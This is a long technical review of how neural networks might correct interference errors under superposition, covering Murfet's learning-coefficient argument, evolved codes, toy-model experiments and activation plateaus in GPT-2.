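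The prediction concerns connections and does not require that few neurons be active. In the worked example, at most 1.6% of the neurons are active at a time, compared with about 20% in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This difference does not count against the theory, because a circuit can also block noise with neurons that are on. A step made of two ReLUs, like the one that renews the on-indicators, is also flat at its upper end, where both neurons are on. A network built from such pairs could have many active neurons and still let noise through in only a few places.

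Experiments with one computing layer have given conflicting results. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, typically with 1,000 neurons and three inputs active. In the trained networks, each neuron had a substantial weight for every input, with about three quarters of the weights positive and the rest negative, and contributed to every output. Newgas estimates that this dense solution has a lower error than the sparse one of Hänni and colleagues when few inputs are active.

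By contrast, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a trained network with a sparse code. The network was trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs using 50 neurons, with a penalty on the fourth power of its errors. According to Shi and colleagues, it used only five to seven of the neurons for each input.

Neither result tests the prediction, which depends on noise that first appears in the second layer. Newgas's inputs were exact, so the network had no interference from earlier layers to block and could spread each computation over all its neurons with little downside.

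Language models may also contain too few independent circuits for the problem to arise at full strength. *Rotations in Superposition* offers two speculative reasons why a model could memorise many facts without many independent circuits. Looking up a fact may take only a few layers, which gives errors little time to accumulate. Facts with the same answer can also share a circuit. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" both end in "Paris", so the network need not keep the two computations separate.

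Bushnaq adds an early observation from attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent parts. Parts of the simplest kind, which each read one direction and write one, rarely outnumbered the neurons in a layer. If this holds up, Td/D in such a model is at most about 1, compared with 4 in the worked example, and errors would not grow exponentially even if idle circuits passed them on. Bushnaq expects much wider models to have more circuits per neuron, but doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit.

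## The argument that training favours error correction

The networks of the last two sections contain or repair their errors because a designer chose their weights. Murfet (2024) argued in *Simple versus Short* that learning can favour repair even if nobody aims for it. The argument is that Bayesian learning favours a solution if many nearby solutions work almost as well. The learning coefficient measures how much room these nearby solutions take up. A program that recovers when the computer misreads part of its code has more of them, because small faults in the code barely affect its output. Bayesian learning therefore favours a program that recovers over an equally accurate program of the same length that does not.

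### Flat neighbourhoods and the learning coefficient

Bayesian learning spreads probability over all settings of the parameters instead of choosing one, and gives more to those that predict the data better. In a continuous space a single point has probability zero, so the probability of a solution means the probability of a small region around it. That region is more probable when the loss is low at its centre and rises slowly around it.

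Suppose a solution has one parameter, whose value differs from the best one by w. If the loss exceeds its minimum by w², it stays within one millionth of the minimum while w is between −0.001 and 0.001, a region 0.002 wide. If the loss instead exceeds its minimum by w⁴, the region is about 0.063 wide.

| Excess loss | Width where it is below 10⁻⁶ | Width where it is below 10⁻¹² | Learning coefficient |
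|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.063 | 0.002 | 1/4 |
| 0 (unused parameter) | whole range | whole range | 0 |

As the permitted excess t goes to zero, the volume of the region shrinks like t^λ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where λ is the learning coefficient. In the simplest models, λ is half the number of parameters in use. In neural networks, the effects of different parameters can cancel or depend on one another, so λ is usually not a simple count, and it also depends on the data. In the discussion under Bushnaq's post *Proof idea* (2025), Murfet interprets λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time the permitted excess is halved.

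Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models of this kind, connects λ to probability. After n training examples, the probability of a region is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ),

where L is the average loss at its centre. In the one-parameter example, the w⁴ solution is about 32 times as probable as the w² solution after a million examples, and about 320 times after ten billion.

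The formula also shows that the preference is weak for a single parameter. After a million examples, lowering λ from 1/2 to 1/4 has the same effect as lowering the average loss by 0.0000035. The preference therefore acts as a tie-breaker between equally accurate solutions, although the effects of many parameters can add up.

### A program that recovers from misreadings

Murfet's example is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads a program from one tape and applies it to data on another. Programs are normally discrete, so they have no close neighbours. Murfet creates neighbours by letting the machine misread the program. Where the program has a 0, the machine reads a 1 with probability w, independently on each reading. The exact program has w = 0, and its neighbours have small positive w.

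A program is robust to s errors at a given position if misreading the symbol at that position up to s times never changes its output. Suppose each reading of the symbol is wrong with probability w. A program that reads it once gives a wrong answer with probability w. A program that reads it three times and takes the majority is robust to one error, and gives a wrong answer with probability 3w² − 2w³, as in von Neumann's majority vote. The excess loss grows like the square of the probability of a wrong answer, so for small w it grows like w² for the first program and w⁴ for the second. Their learning coefficients are therefore 1/2 and 1/4.

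The square comes from assuming that the data contain a few wrong answers, so very rare mistakes by the program barely raise the loss. With perfect data, the loss would grow in proportion to the error probability itself, and the coefficients would be 1 and 1/2. Training would still favour the program that recovers.

In general, a program robust to s errors fails only after s + 1 misreadings, so the symbol contributes at most 1/(2s + 2). Murfet's post proves the slightly weaker bound 1/(s + 2).

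### From one symbol to a whole program

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, extended the analysis to errors anywhere in the program. Their main tool is the error syndrome, by which they mean the pattern of misreadings in one run. (In coding theory, a syndrome is usually a quantity that reveals which error has occurred.) They proved that the shape of the loss around a program depends on how many syndromes of each kind change its output. If wᵢ is the probability of misreading i, and gᵢ(x) is the number of ways in which that misreading alone can spoil the answer on input x, then to second order the excess loss behaves like the average over inputs of

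(g₁(x)w₁ + g₂(x)w₂ + …)².

Murfet and Troiani's worked example is a program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It has six rules, which allow 30 kinds of misreading. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 misreadings, 24 never changed the answer when they occurred alone. Three of the other six affected only the string BA, so a change in one could offset a change in another. As a result, the loss curves upwards in only four of the 30 directions.

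If a program gives the right output despite any C misreadings, its learning coefficient is at most d/(2(C + 1)), where d is the number of kinds of misreading. The latest version of the paper applies this bound to a chosen set of misreadings, because even the small example gives a wrong output for some of the 30 kinds. For the 24 harmless kinds, the bound lowers the limit on the coefficient from 12 to 6.

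However, most of these 24 are harmless for reasons that have little to do with error correction. Some belong to rules that the program never uses on these inputs, and others change what it writes after it has found the answer. The learning coefficient falls whether an instruction is irrelevant or its errors are corrected. A low coefficient is therefore not evidence of error correction, and a preference for low coefficients may simply produce shorter programs.

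Murfet's comparison also assumes programs of equal length, whereas repair usually needs extra instructions. These instructions tend to raise the coefficient, while the protection they give lowers it. Murfet and Troiani say that majority voting seems to help if the voting itself is reliable. They consider it an important open question whether repair still lowers the coefficient when the machine can also misread the repair instructions, a case that calls for fault tolerance rather than error correction alone.

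### Codes that evolve under noise

Simulated evolution has found error-correcting codes without any Bayesian calculation. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023), in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, evolved small networks of on-off nodes. A typical network had eight nodes. At each step, every node updated according to the states of up to three nodes, and noise then flipped each node with a probability of about 1%. Two nodes received the inputs, and after several steps another node had to hold the answer, for example the AND of the inputs. The number of steps varied, so the network had to keep its answer stable. The last update was free of noise. Otherwise, the answer could never have been more reliable than a single node.

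Selection depended only on how often a network's answer was wrong. Of 150 populations started from random networks, over 80% reached an error rate below that of a single node. The median error rate was almost ten times lower than a single node's. Most networks stored the two possible answers as patterns that differed in nearly every node, and a disturbed network returned to its stored pattern within a step or two. The search tried only about 10⁸ of some 10⁴⁰ possible networks.

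McCourt and colleagues attribute this success to how mutations affect the networks. They call a mutation lethal if it makes a network compute the wrong function even without noise. Most mutations were lethal to networks without error correction, but only a small percentage were lethal to networks with it. Networks with error correction survived three mutations in a row as often as the others survived one. They could therefore change more before they failed, which gave them more chances to find a better error-correcting code.

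This resembles Murfet's argument, since a network with a code has many neighbours that also work. But the noise was present from the start, and McCourt and colleagues state that nothing would favour the first, weak code without it. They also evolved networks to compute two separate ANDs. The networks split into two independent modules when there was noise, but looked like random graphs when there was none.

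### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

Language models learn by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss from one starting point and does not compare the volumes of different regions of parameter space. It favours a flat region only if that region is easier to reach or harder to leave than others. In *Proof idea*, Bushnaq describes gradient descent as an approximation to Bayesian learning that takes little computation, because far more parameter settings correspond to simple programs than to complex ones and training steps therefore tend towards the simple ones. Bushnaq also acknowledges that gradient descent fails on some problems that Bayesian learning can solve, such as learning parity.

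The evolved networks give the argument some support, because mutation and selection do not compare volumes either. But a random mutation can easily destroy a fragile network, whereas a gradient step is calculated to reduce the loss. Murfet wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether neural network training favours error correction, and suggested backup attention heads, which take over when another head fails, as a possible sign of it.

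### What repair costs

Redundant copies take up parameters that could serve other features. The learning coefficient does not directly measure this loss of capacity. If a network stores one number in three weights and uses their median, only the median has to match the target, so the coefficient is 1/2, the same as for a single weight. But if the two extra weights could have improved the network's predictions, using them as copies leaves the average loss higher than it could be. After a billion examples, a reduction of 0.001 in the average loss outweighs a reduction of about 48,000 in the learning coefficient. Murfet's argument is therefore most plausible for networks with spare capacity, but superposition suggests that capacity is scarce.

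A network can have a much lower learning coefficient with a restoring step than with copies. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 on-off features, at most one of which is active at a time, and should output 1 whenever one is active. If the network uses the sum directly, each of the 100 weights has to be exactly 1, and the learning coefficient is 50. If the sum first passes through the step function of Hänni and colleagues, any sum above 2/3 becomes exactly 1, so small errors in the 100 weights do no harm. Only the step's two thresholds and two output weights have to be right, and together they add at most 2 to the learning coefficient.

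This calculation strongly favours repair, but it depends on the features being on-off. Bushnaq considered whether a transformer that stores a whole program in its weights could need fewer parameters per bit if it used blocks that correct errors in the activations. At the time of the discussion, it was unclear whether this would work.

### Training without faults

Ordinary hardware makes almost no random errors, so training has almost none to select against. In principle, Murfet's argument does not depend on hardware errors. The exact program never misreads its code, and its faulty neighbours matter only because Bayesian learning assigns them probability.

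An experiment on language models suggests that ordinary training does not protect against random faults. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained thousands of models with 8 million to 930 million parameters. In some, they set random blocks of four numbers in the matrix products to zero, both during training and afterwards. Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly when faults appeared, and at high enough fault rates more training data made their predictions worse. Models trained with faults lost almost no further capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

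The Bayesian argument suggests that ordinary training moves towards more robust solutions as the data increases, so more data should have made the models less fragile. The experiment does not refute the argument, because setting weights to zero is a large change and the learning coefficient describes only very small ones. The experiment is also weak evidence about interference, because a network might remove interference without tolerating missing weights.

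The models trained with faults seemed to learn some form of protection. McCourt and colleagues compared the size of each one with that of an ordinary model that predicts equally well on reliable hardware. As the models trained with faults grew, the ordinary model's size as a share of theirs first fell and then rose. If the models were using simple repetition, this share should have kept falling, so the researchers suspect that they learn more efficient codes, whose overhead stays a fixed share of the model. The researchers inferred this from performance and have not identified a code in the weights or activations. It is also unknown whether the trend continues in much larger models.

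### Wrong weights and wrong activations

Murfet's argument concerns errors in the program, which in a neural network would be wrong weights, whereas interference disturbs activations. The Turing machine makes the two seem more alike than they are, because it draws a fresh symbol at each reading, so later readings can outvote a misreading. In the version by Murfet and Troiani, it also recomputes earlier results with fresh draws whenever it needs them again. A wrong weight in a network stays the same at every use, so using it three times and voting would not help.

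Still, a wrong weight can affect the output only through the activations it changes. A restoring step that removes small errors from activations therefore also removes the effect of small errors in the weights before it, as in the example with 100 features. This happened in the evolved networks, whose codes developed as protection against flipped nodes but also protected the networks from mutations.

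Tolerance to weight changes does not imply error correction. A network may tolerate changes to a weight because the weight barely affects its output, or because other weights can compensate, and neither property removes interference. Even if gradient descent prefers flat solutions, it could find them without the network learning to correct its activations.

### Interference as a source of pressure

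A reader's comment on *Simple versus Short* suggests a more direct reason for error correction. If training packs many short programs into one network, the programs interfere with one another and have to keep "fixing" their data. This interference occurs on ordinary inputs, so it raises the loss whenever it harms predictions. Gradient descent can therefore favour error correction even without hardware faults or a preference among equally accurate solutions.

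Error correction can also be worth the capacity it uses. In the crude model of depth from the first section, each layer adds interference of 0.14 and, without repair, passes on all the error it receives. Suppose repair takes up half the width of every layer. The new interference per layer rises by a factor of √2 to 0.2, but if each layer also halves the error it receives, the total levels off at about 0.23. Without repair, the total reaches 0.245 after three layers and keeps growing. Repair would therefore lower the total error from the third layer onwards, provided that errors would otherwise accumulate and that half the width is enough to halve them. The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues needs far more room than this at realistic widths.

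Training can also reduce the harm from interference in other ways, such as storing fewer features or cancelling particular overlaps between them. Because these overlaps stay fixed, a network might deal with the most harmful interference case by case. Random faults occur in a different place each time, so they favour a general repair mechanism.

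## Experiments on small networks trained under interference

Training could lead a network to repair interference, avoid it or even use it. Small networks trained on artificial data can show which of these outcomes gradient descent produces, because researchers know the true features and can inspect every weight.

### The compressed-computation model

The first candidate for computation in superposition in this line of work was a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues built it in 2025 to test methods that split a network's weights into parts. Each of its 100 inputs is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A fixed matrix writes the inputs along random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream and adds its results to it, and the transpose of the fixed matrix reads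 out the outputs. The target output for each input x is x + ReLU(x). The stream already carries x, so the neurons seem to have only ReLU(x) left to compute.

Without superposition, the network could use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. ReLU(x)² averages 1/6 for an active input, so ignoring half the inputs gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and treated all 100 inputs alike.

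Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the residual stream. The 100 directions are only nearly perpendicular, so reading one input from the stream also picks up a small fraction of every other active input, typically about 3%. The neurons have to compensate for this, so their effective target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a fixed matrix of small numbers that mixes the inputs.

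The mixing makes the task easier. Neurons that serve several inputs leak each input into the outputs for the others. All of this leakage is error if the target is ReLU(x) alone, but if the target also includes Mx, the network can arrange the leakage to match M, so that it becomes part of the correct output. The trained weights fit this explanation, since the directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues.

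Bhagat and colleagues confirmed the role of M in two ways. They trained simpler networks directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, with the typical size of M's entries ranging from 0 to 0.08. With sparse inputs and no mixing, the loss did not fall below 0.083. As the entries grew, the loss first fell almost in proportion, then rose. They also trained a network with mixing and then continued its training without it. The loss immediately rose to 0.083 or higher, so the network's advantage depended on the mixing itself, which had not merely helped training find a good way to compute the ReLUs. They did not fully work out how the trained network operates.

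### Why squared error does not favour superposition

Without the mixing, the network ignores half its inputs, largely because of the choice of loss. In July 2026, Linda Linsefors and a co-author showed why the loss has this effect, after the same problem had spoiled some of Linsefors's own experiments. They considered on-off features that a network stores in fewer dimensions than there are features and reads out linearly. Suppose there are three features and two dimensions, and exactly one feature is active at a time. The table gives the total error over the three outputs, averaged over the three possible active features.

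| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two features have a dimension each, the third has none | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One feature has its own dimension, the other two share one | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Three directions at 120° to one another | 1/3 | 1/27 |

In the first arrangement, the network makes an error of 1 whenever the third feature is active. In the second, it cannot distinguish between the two sharing features, so its best estimate is ½ for each when either is active. In the third, the output is 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for the other two, which gives three errors of size 1/3. The three arrangements are equally good under squared error, but the fourth power penalises one large error much more than many small ones.

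The tie also holds for other numbers of features. With T features, D dimensions and one feature active at a time, the best linear decoder makes the whole network a projection onto D dimensions. Its squared errors over the T possible inputs then add up to T − D for any feature directions that span all D dimensions. When several features are active at once, the tie is no longer exact, but Linsefors and the co-author found no sign that squared error then favours superposition.

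Their experiments on networks with three to five features and two dimensions agreed with the calculation. Training on squared error produced a different, irregular arrangement in each run, often with two features almost on top of each other. Training on the fourth power of the error produced regular arrangements when one feature was active at a time. The toy models of 2022 did learn superposition with squared error, but they had a ReLU on their outputs, which removed negative interference without increasing the loss.

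### Learned codewords

Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on the work of Bhagat and colleagues, suggested a loss that penalises large errors more heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and minimised the average fourth power of the error. Each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time. The 50 neurons had no biases, and there was no noise.

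The trained network computed all 100 functions about equally well. A network that handles half the inputs perfectly and ignores the rest has a loss 28 times as high by the same measure. Replacing the exponent 4 with 2.5, 3, 6 or 8 led to similarly even errors, but with an exponent of 2, the network again ignored half the inputs.

The weights from inputs to neurons fell into two clearly separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each input had large weights to only five to seven neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords, so two codewords shared about half a neuron on average.

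If one input is 0.5 and the others are zero, its codeword neurons receive about 0.17 each. The other neurons receive −0.01, which their ReLUs turn into zero. If the input is −0.5, its codeword neurons stay off and the others receive only 0.01, so the output is close to zero, as it should be. The output weights are almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the linear map that comes closest to undoing them. Each output therefore depends mainly on the codeword neurons of its own input.

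Two kinds of substitution support this account. First, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one input produced onto another input's codeword neurons. For every pair with codewords of equal length, the strongest output was then the second input's, so the choice of neurons identifies the input. Second, they rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight inside the codewords, one outside, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. The ratio was 1.12 with hand-made codewords of five neurons each, arranged to overlap as little as possible, and 1.90 with random codewords. This suggests that the particular codewords hardly matter as long as their overlaps are small and even.

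These sparse codewords resemble the random subsets of neurons in the theory of Hänni and colleagues, but the network has no equivalent of their rounding layer. For positive inputs, its output rises linearly with a slope of about 0.81. The low slope is a response to interference, because shrinking every output also shrinks the leaks into the many outputs that should be zero. But it doesn't separate signal from error. If an input is 0.5 when it should be 0.4, the output is too high by the same proportion. Ten such layers in sequence would shrink the signal to about 12% of its size, and a later layer that restored the scale would also enlarge the interference.

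Borobia and colleagues also found that the choice of loss affects interference, in 400 small networks up to 400 neurons wide. They calculated how much interference remains with the best linear readouts that the learned directions allow. It was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum in networks trained with squared error, and within 0.02% of the minimum in networks trained with the fourth power of the error. However, random directions come just as close, so a value near the minimum is not evidence that training has found an especially good code. The trained directions did beat untrained ones on another measure, the largest number of active features for which linear decoding can be guaranteed, by 42% at the smallest width but only 18% at the largest.

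### A learned Bloom filter

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) reported that a network trained by gradient descent learned a similar code in a different task. Each input is a sum of a few token vectors, each scaled by a random positive strength, and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The network has a single ReLU layer and must give equal probability to the tokens in the sum and none to the others, so it has to remove the effect of the strengths.

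A Bloom filter is a data structure that records which items are in a set. It assigns each item a random group of positions, called its hash, and switches on the positions of every item in the set. To test an item, it checks whether all the item's positions are on. Items in the set always pass, but an absent item also passes if the items in the set happen to cover all its positions. For example, if 30% of positions are on and each hash has ten positions, an absent item passes about six times in a million.

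Gibson's hand-built version stores the hashes in the weights. Before the ReLU layer, a position's value depends on the strengths of the tokens that use it and on how many there are. The layer then computes

x − ReLU(x − a)

for each position, where a is a fixed level below the smallest token strength. Values of 0.5 and 1.2 both become a, while 0 stays 0. What remains is a record of which positions are on, and a linear readout gives the highest score to tokens whose hashes are fully covered.

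The trained network seems to work in much the same way. Its input weights are either near zero or clearly positive, and its output weights are negative in exactly the matching places. On the inputs Gibson examined, the layer squeezed a wide range of positive values into a narrow band. The rare failures also looked like those of a Bloom filter, since an absent token whose hash was covered received about as much probability as the correct ones. Gibson did not fully explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal.

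This layer is a restoring step learned in training, but it restores only the values that should be on. It moves large positive values to a common level, but leaves a stray 0.05 unchanged at a position that should be off. A ReLU with a negative bias does the opposite, removing small stray values while preserving the differences among large ones, so a network would need both to restore on-off features completely. The clamp also suited this task because the strengths of the features were irrelevant. In the ReLU task of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the same clamp would have destroyed the answer, which depends on those strengths.

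### A trained denoising network

Hänni and colleagues' paper on the rounding layer left open whether a network could learn to denoise features while using superposition. One of the paper's co-authors tested a simplified version of this problem in January 2026. The input was a long list of zeros with two or three ones, plus a small amount of Gaussian noise on every entry, and the network had to return the list without the noise. In the main experiment, the list had 3,072 entries and the network's only hidden layer had 1,024 neurons, so that layer had to use superposition.

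Ordinary squared error would have pushed the network toward outputting zero everywhere. For an input with two ones, that would give a total squared error of only 2, whereas getting both ones right but erring by 0.05 on each of the other 3,070 outputs would give 7.7. The experiment therefore used a loss that gave the rare ones more weight.

The network's activation function was tanh(x)³, chosen to simplify the theory. This function is very flat near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. It reduces a stray input of 0.1 to 0.001. It maps a signal of 1.5 to 0.74, and adding 0.1 to that signal raises the output by only 0.04. The function therefore already has the shape of a restoring step, which a ReLU network would need several neurons to build, but training still had to find weights that used it.

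The trained weights fell into discrete clusters. Most weights from inputs to neurons were close to zero, and the rest were near +1.5 or −1.5. A comparison network had more neurons than inputs and about the same number of total weights. Its weights took five values, apart from tiny numerical errors. In the network with superposition, the clusters were in roughly the same places, but the weights within each cluster were widely scattered.

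The scatter comes from how features share neurons. If there are enough neurons, each can serve a single feature, and all features can have the same weights. In superposition, some pairs of features inevitably share more neurons than others. The theory behind the experiment suggests that a nearly random pattern of sharing is close to optimal, and each weight then adjusts slightly to the overlaps around it. Physicists call a system frustrated if it cannot satisfy all its local constraints at once, and such systems often settle into one of many irregular states. The irregularity in these networks is fixed once training ends and would appear even with unlimited data.

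This means that small differences between weights need not reflect differences between the features' roles. The theory predicts a normal distribution within each cluster, but the outer clusters had further structure that remains unexplained. A version with a more common activation function and a different loss also formed clusters, though in a more complicated arrangement.

The experiment shows that training can produce a denoising code in a compressed layer. It provides less direct evidence about interference, because the noise was random and each feature arrived on its own input line. A correction layer in a deep network would receive features that already overlap, with errors that depend on which other features are active.

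### Noise during training

Earlier work had shown that noise can push a network towards sparse activity. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a single layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They added Gaussian noise to the inputs and measured the squared error between the outputs and the clean images. As the noise increased, the neurons' learned biases became more negative, and fewer neurons were active on any one image.

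The way a ReLU treats noise explains this. If a neuron's input is exactly at the threshold, a negative disturbance has no effect but a positive one passes through, so noise with standard deviation σ raises the average output by 0.4σ. If the input is 2σ below the threshold, the average rises by only 0.008σ. An input 2σ above the threshold gives the same small rise, but nearly all the noise then passes through. Neurons therefore do best if their inputs are usually far below the threshold and jump far above it when needed. Larger weights would not help, because they amplify the noise along with the signal. Each neuron instead specialises in a pattern that excites it strongly.

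This partly supports the theory of circuits in superposition, which relies on negative biases to keep idle circuits silent. Training evidently finds that solution when the network's inputs are noisy, and activity stayed sparse after Bricken and colleagues removed the noise. But their network had more neurons than inputs, and the noise came from outside it, so the experiment does not show how a network handles interference that it produces itself.

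Linsefors addressed this more directly in preliminary runs, training a network with one computing layer to run more small circuits than it had neurons, with only one or a few circuits active at a time. Each circuit spread over many neurons when there was no noise, but used far fewer when the inputs had random noise to imitate interference from earlier layers. The result with noise agrees with the earlier prediction that each circuit will use only a small share of the neurons.

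Each circuit used close to the smallest possible number of neurons, and the network largely gave up superposition. Linsefors had expected circuits to use few enough neurons to limit noise but enough to remain distinguishable. However, the runs used squared error, which gives no reason to keep circuits distinguishable in this way. The results still suggest that noise reduces the number of connections, but they do not suggest that a network can combine the resulting protection from noise with superposition.

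Noise may even reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the activations of a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many features a network represents, and finds that dropout systematically lowers this estimate. A network trained with noise could therefore be more reliable because it represents fewer features, without having learned to correct errors.

### When interference is useful

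Most of these experiments use features that occur independently. Real features are often correlated, and the overlap between two of them can then carry useful information. In the simplest case, two features always occur together and share one dimension, each with a vector of length √½. When both are present at strength 1, each reading has the correct value of 1, with ½ coming from the feature itself and ½ from interference by the other, so removing the interference would halve the reading.

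Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found this effect with real text. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each passage. They trained a network like the toy models of 2022 to compress each list of words into between 200 and 1,000 dimensions and rebuild it with a ReLU at the output. Training minimised squared error and added no noise.

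Even for a single feature, the word "Beatles", the network used some interference and filtered out the rest. When the input contained only that word, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, its reconstruction accounted for more than half of the word's variance, because correlated words such as the band members' surnames contributed to the output. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". In similar passages without the word, a negative bias and the ReLU usually kept the output at zero.

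Prieto and colleagues also explain when training favours this arrangement. If m dimensions capture all the variation in the data, a linear network can rebuild every feature exactly, with interference supplying whatever the feature's own direction leaves out. The squared lengths of the feature vectors then add up to m. Filtering out interference requires vectors of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features, which is much larger. Useful interference was therefore more common in networks with few dimensions and in those trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also standard for language models.

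In this arrangement, related words form clusters. The twelve months form a circle because each month appears most often with its neighbours, and a linear decoder recovers 98% of the months' variance. Such patterns also occur in language models, where independent features would not explain them. But the experiment had only one compressed layer and simple features, and there is no complete theory of when a network will use interference and when it will filter it out.

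Error correction should therefore not aim to remove all interference. Correlations make some combinations of features much more likely than others, and an error-correcting code likewise relies on only some patterns being valid. If several words about the Beatles are present, an uncertain reading for "Beatles" is probably correct. But relying on correlations favours the usual combination even when the input is unusual, so a surprising but correct feature could look like an error.

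### Whether any network learned repeated restoration

No trained network in these experiments repeatedly restores a signal across several layers. Each has only one compressed layer, so training puts little pressure on the network to keep errors from accumulating. Gibson's network and the denoising network come closest, with one restoring step each. The evolved networks of McCourt and colleagues maintained a signal over many steps, but they had random faults at every step and were not trained by gradient descent.

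Shi and colleagues caution that the solutions of small trained models depend on architecture and loss. In the compressed-computation model, for example, changing the exponent from 2 to 2.5 was enough to turn a network that ignored half its inputs into one that handled all of them. Shi and colleagues also caution that being able to decode a feature does not establish that later computation uses it.

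A suitable test would need at least two compressed layers in a row and a task in which later steps depend on many intermediate results. Researchers could then disturb one layer slightly and measure whether the next layers shrink the disturbance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list deeper networks as future work and ask whether anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues would appear in them. The source of the errors would matter because random noise favours general repair more than fixed interference does. A network trained with added noise could therefore learn restoring steps that it would not learn from its own interference.

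## Experiments that perturb the activations of language models

Unlike the small trained networks, language models have dozens of layers in sequence, so researchers can disturb one layer and measure how the disturbance changes as it passes through the later ones. But nobody knows a language model's true features, so experimenters have to compare directions that may be features with directions that probably are not.

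### What a correcting network should do

If a network has layers like the constructed correction layer, its output should change only once a disturbance to its activations passes a certain size. A plot of the change in output against the size of the disturbance should therefore begin with a flat stretch, called the activation plateau.

The length of the plateau should also depend on the direction of the disturbance. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, a disturbance of length 5 in a random direction typically changes a feature's reading by 5/√768, or about 0.18, which a threshold of 0.5 would remove. A disturbance along the feature's own direction reaches that threshold at a length of only 0.5. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this pattern feature-specific error correction, in which a network is robust to disturbances in general but less robust along feature directions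 than along mixtures of them.

### Plateaus in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for both effects. They perturbed the last token's activation early in the network and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In one version, they rotated the activation without changing its length. When they started from real activations, rotating in a random direction hardly changed the predictions until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, even small rotations changed the predictions.

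One proposed explanation is that a real activation contains perhaps 100 active features out of 20,000, whereas a random disturbance changes all 20,000 slightly, and the network suppresses each small change.

The second effect was harder to test without known features. As a substitute, Heimersheim and Mendel moved one real activation towards another, which should change a few hundred features and leave the rest unchanged. The plateau ended sooner than when they moved towards an artificial activation.

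Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Each direction was a target minus the original activation, so each disturbance also removed part of the original activation, and this removal seemed to account for much of the effect. They replaced these directions with differences between two activations unrelated to the original. Real and artificial differences then had almost the same effect. Heimersheim added a note to the 2024 report saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions. The result on plateaus does not depend on this comparison, because it came from applying the same kind of disturbance around both real and artificial activations.

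### Where plateaus arise

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". The output of a small Qwen2 model stayed close to its output for the first prompt, then jumped and stayed close to its output for the second. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. They interpret this as movement within a single stable region.

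They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and models of up to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models, the output changed at an almost steady rate along the whole path. The jump grew sharper with training and was sharper in larger models. Plateaus therefore result from training rather than the architecture. They are also much larger than the regions in which every unit in the network stays either on or off, since hundreds or thousands of units switched along a path with only one visible jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

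In October 2025, Heimersheim and a co-author traced the effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Plateaus formed gradually, and each further layer made them flatter and the jump sharper. To find which component was responsible, they held the output of one type of component at its average along the path. Fixing the outputs of the feedforward blocks, which process each token separately, removed the plateaus completely, while fixing the attention outputs, which bring in information from other tokens, changed little. The plateaus were still present in a version of the model without normalisation steps.

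The feedforward blocks were most sensitive to their inputs at the jump and less sensitive on either side. Over many layers these differences multiply and pull points on the path towards one end or the other. Von Neumann's restoring organ also works over several rounds. However, these experiments measured the distance to each end as a share of the total. A plateau on this scale may mean that the layers shrink small differences near the two prompts, or that they enlarge the difference between the prompts. Both make errors smaller relative to the signal, but only shrinking the small differences reduces the errors themselves.

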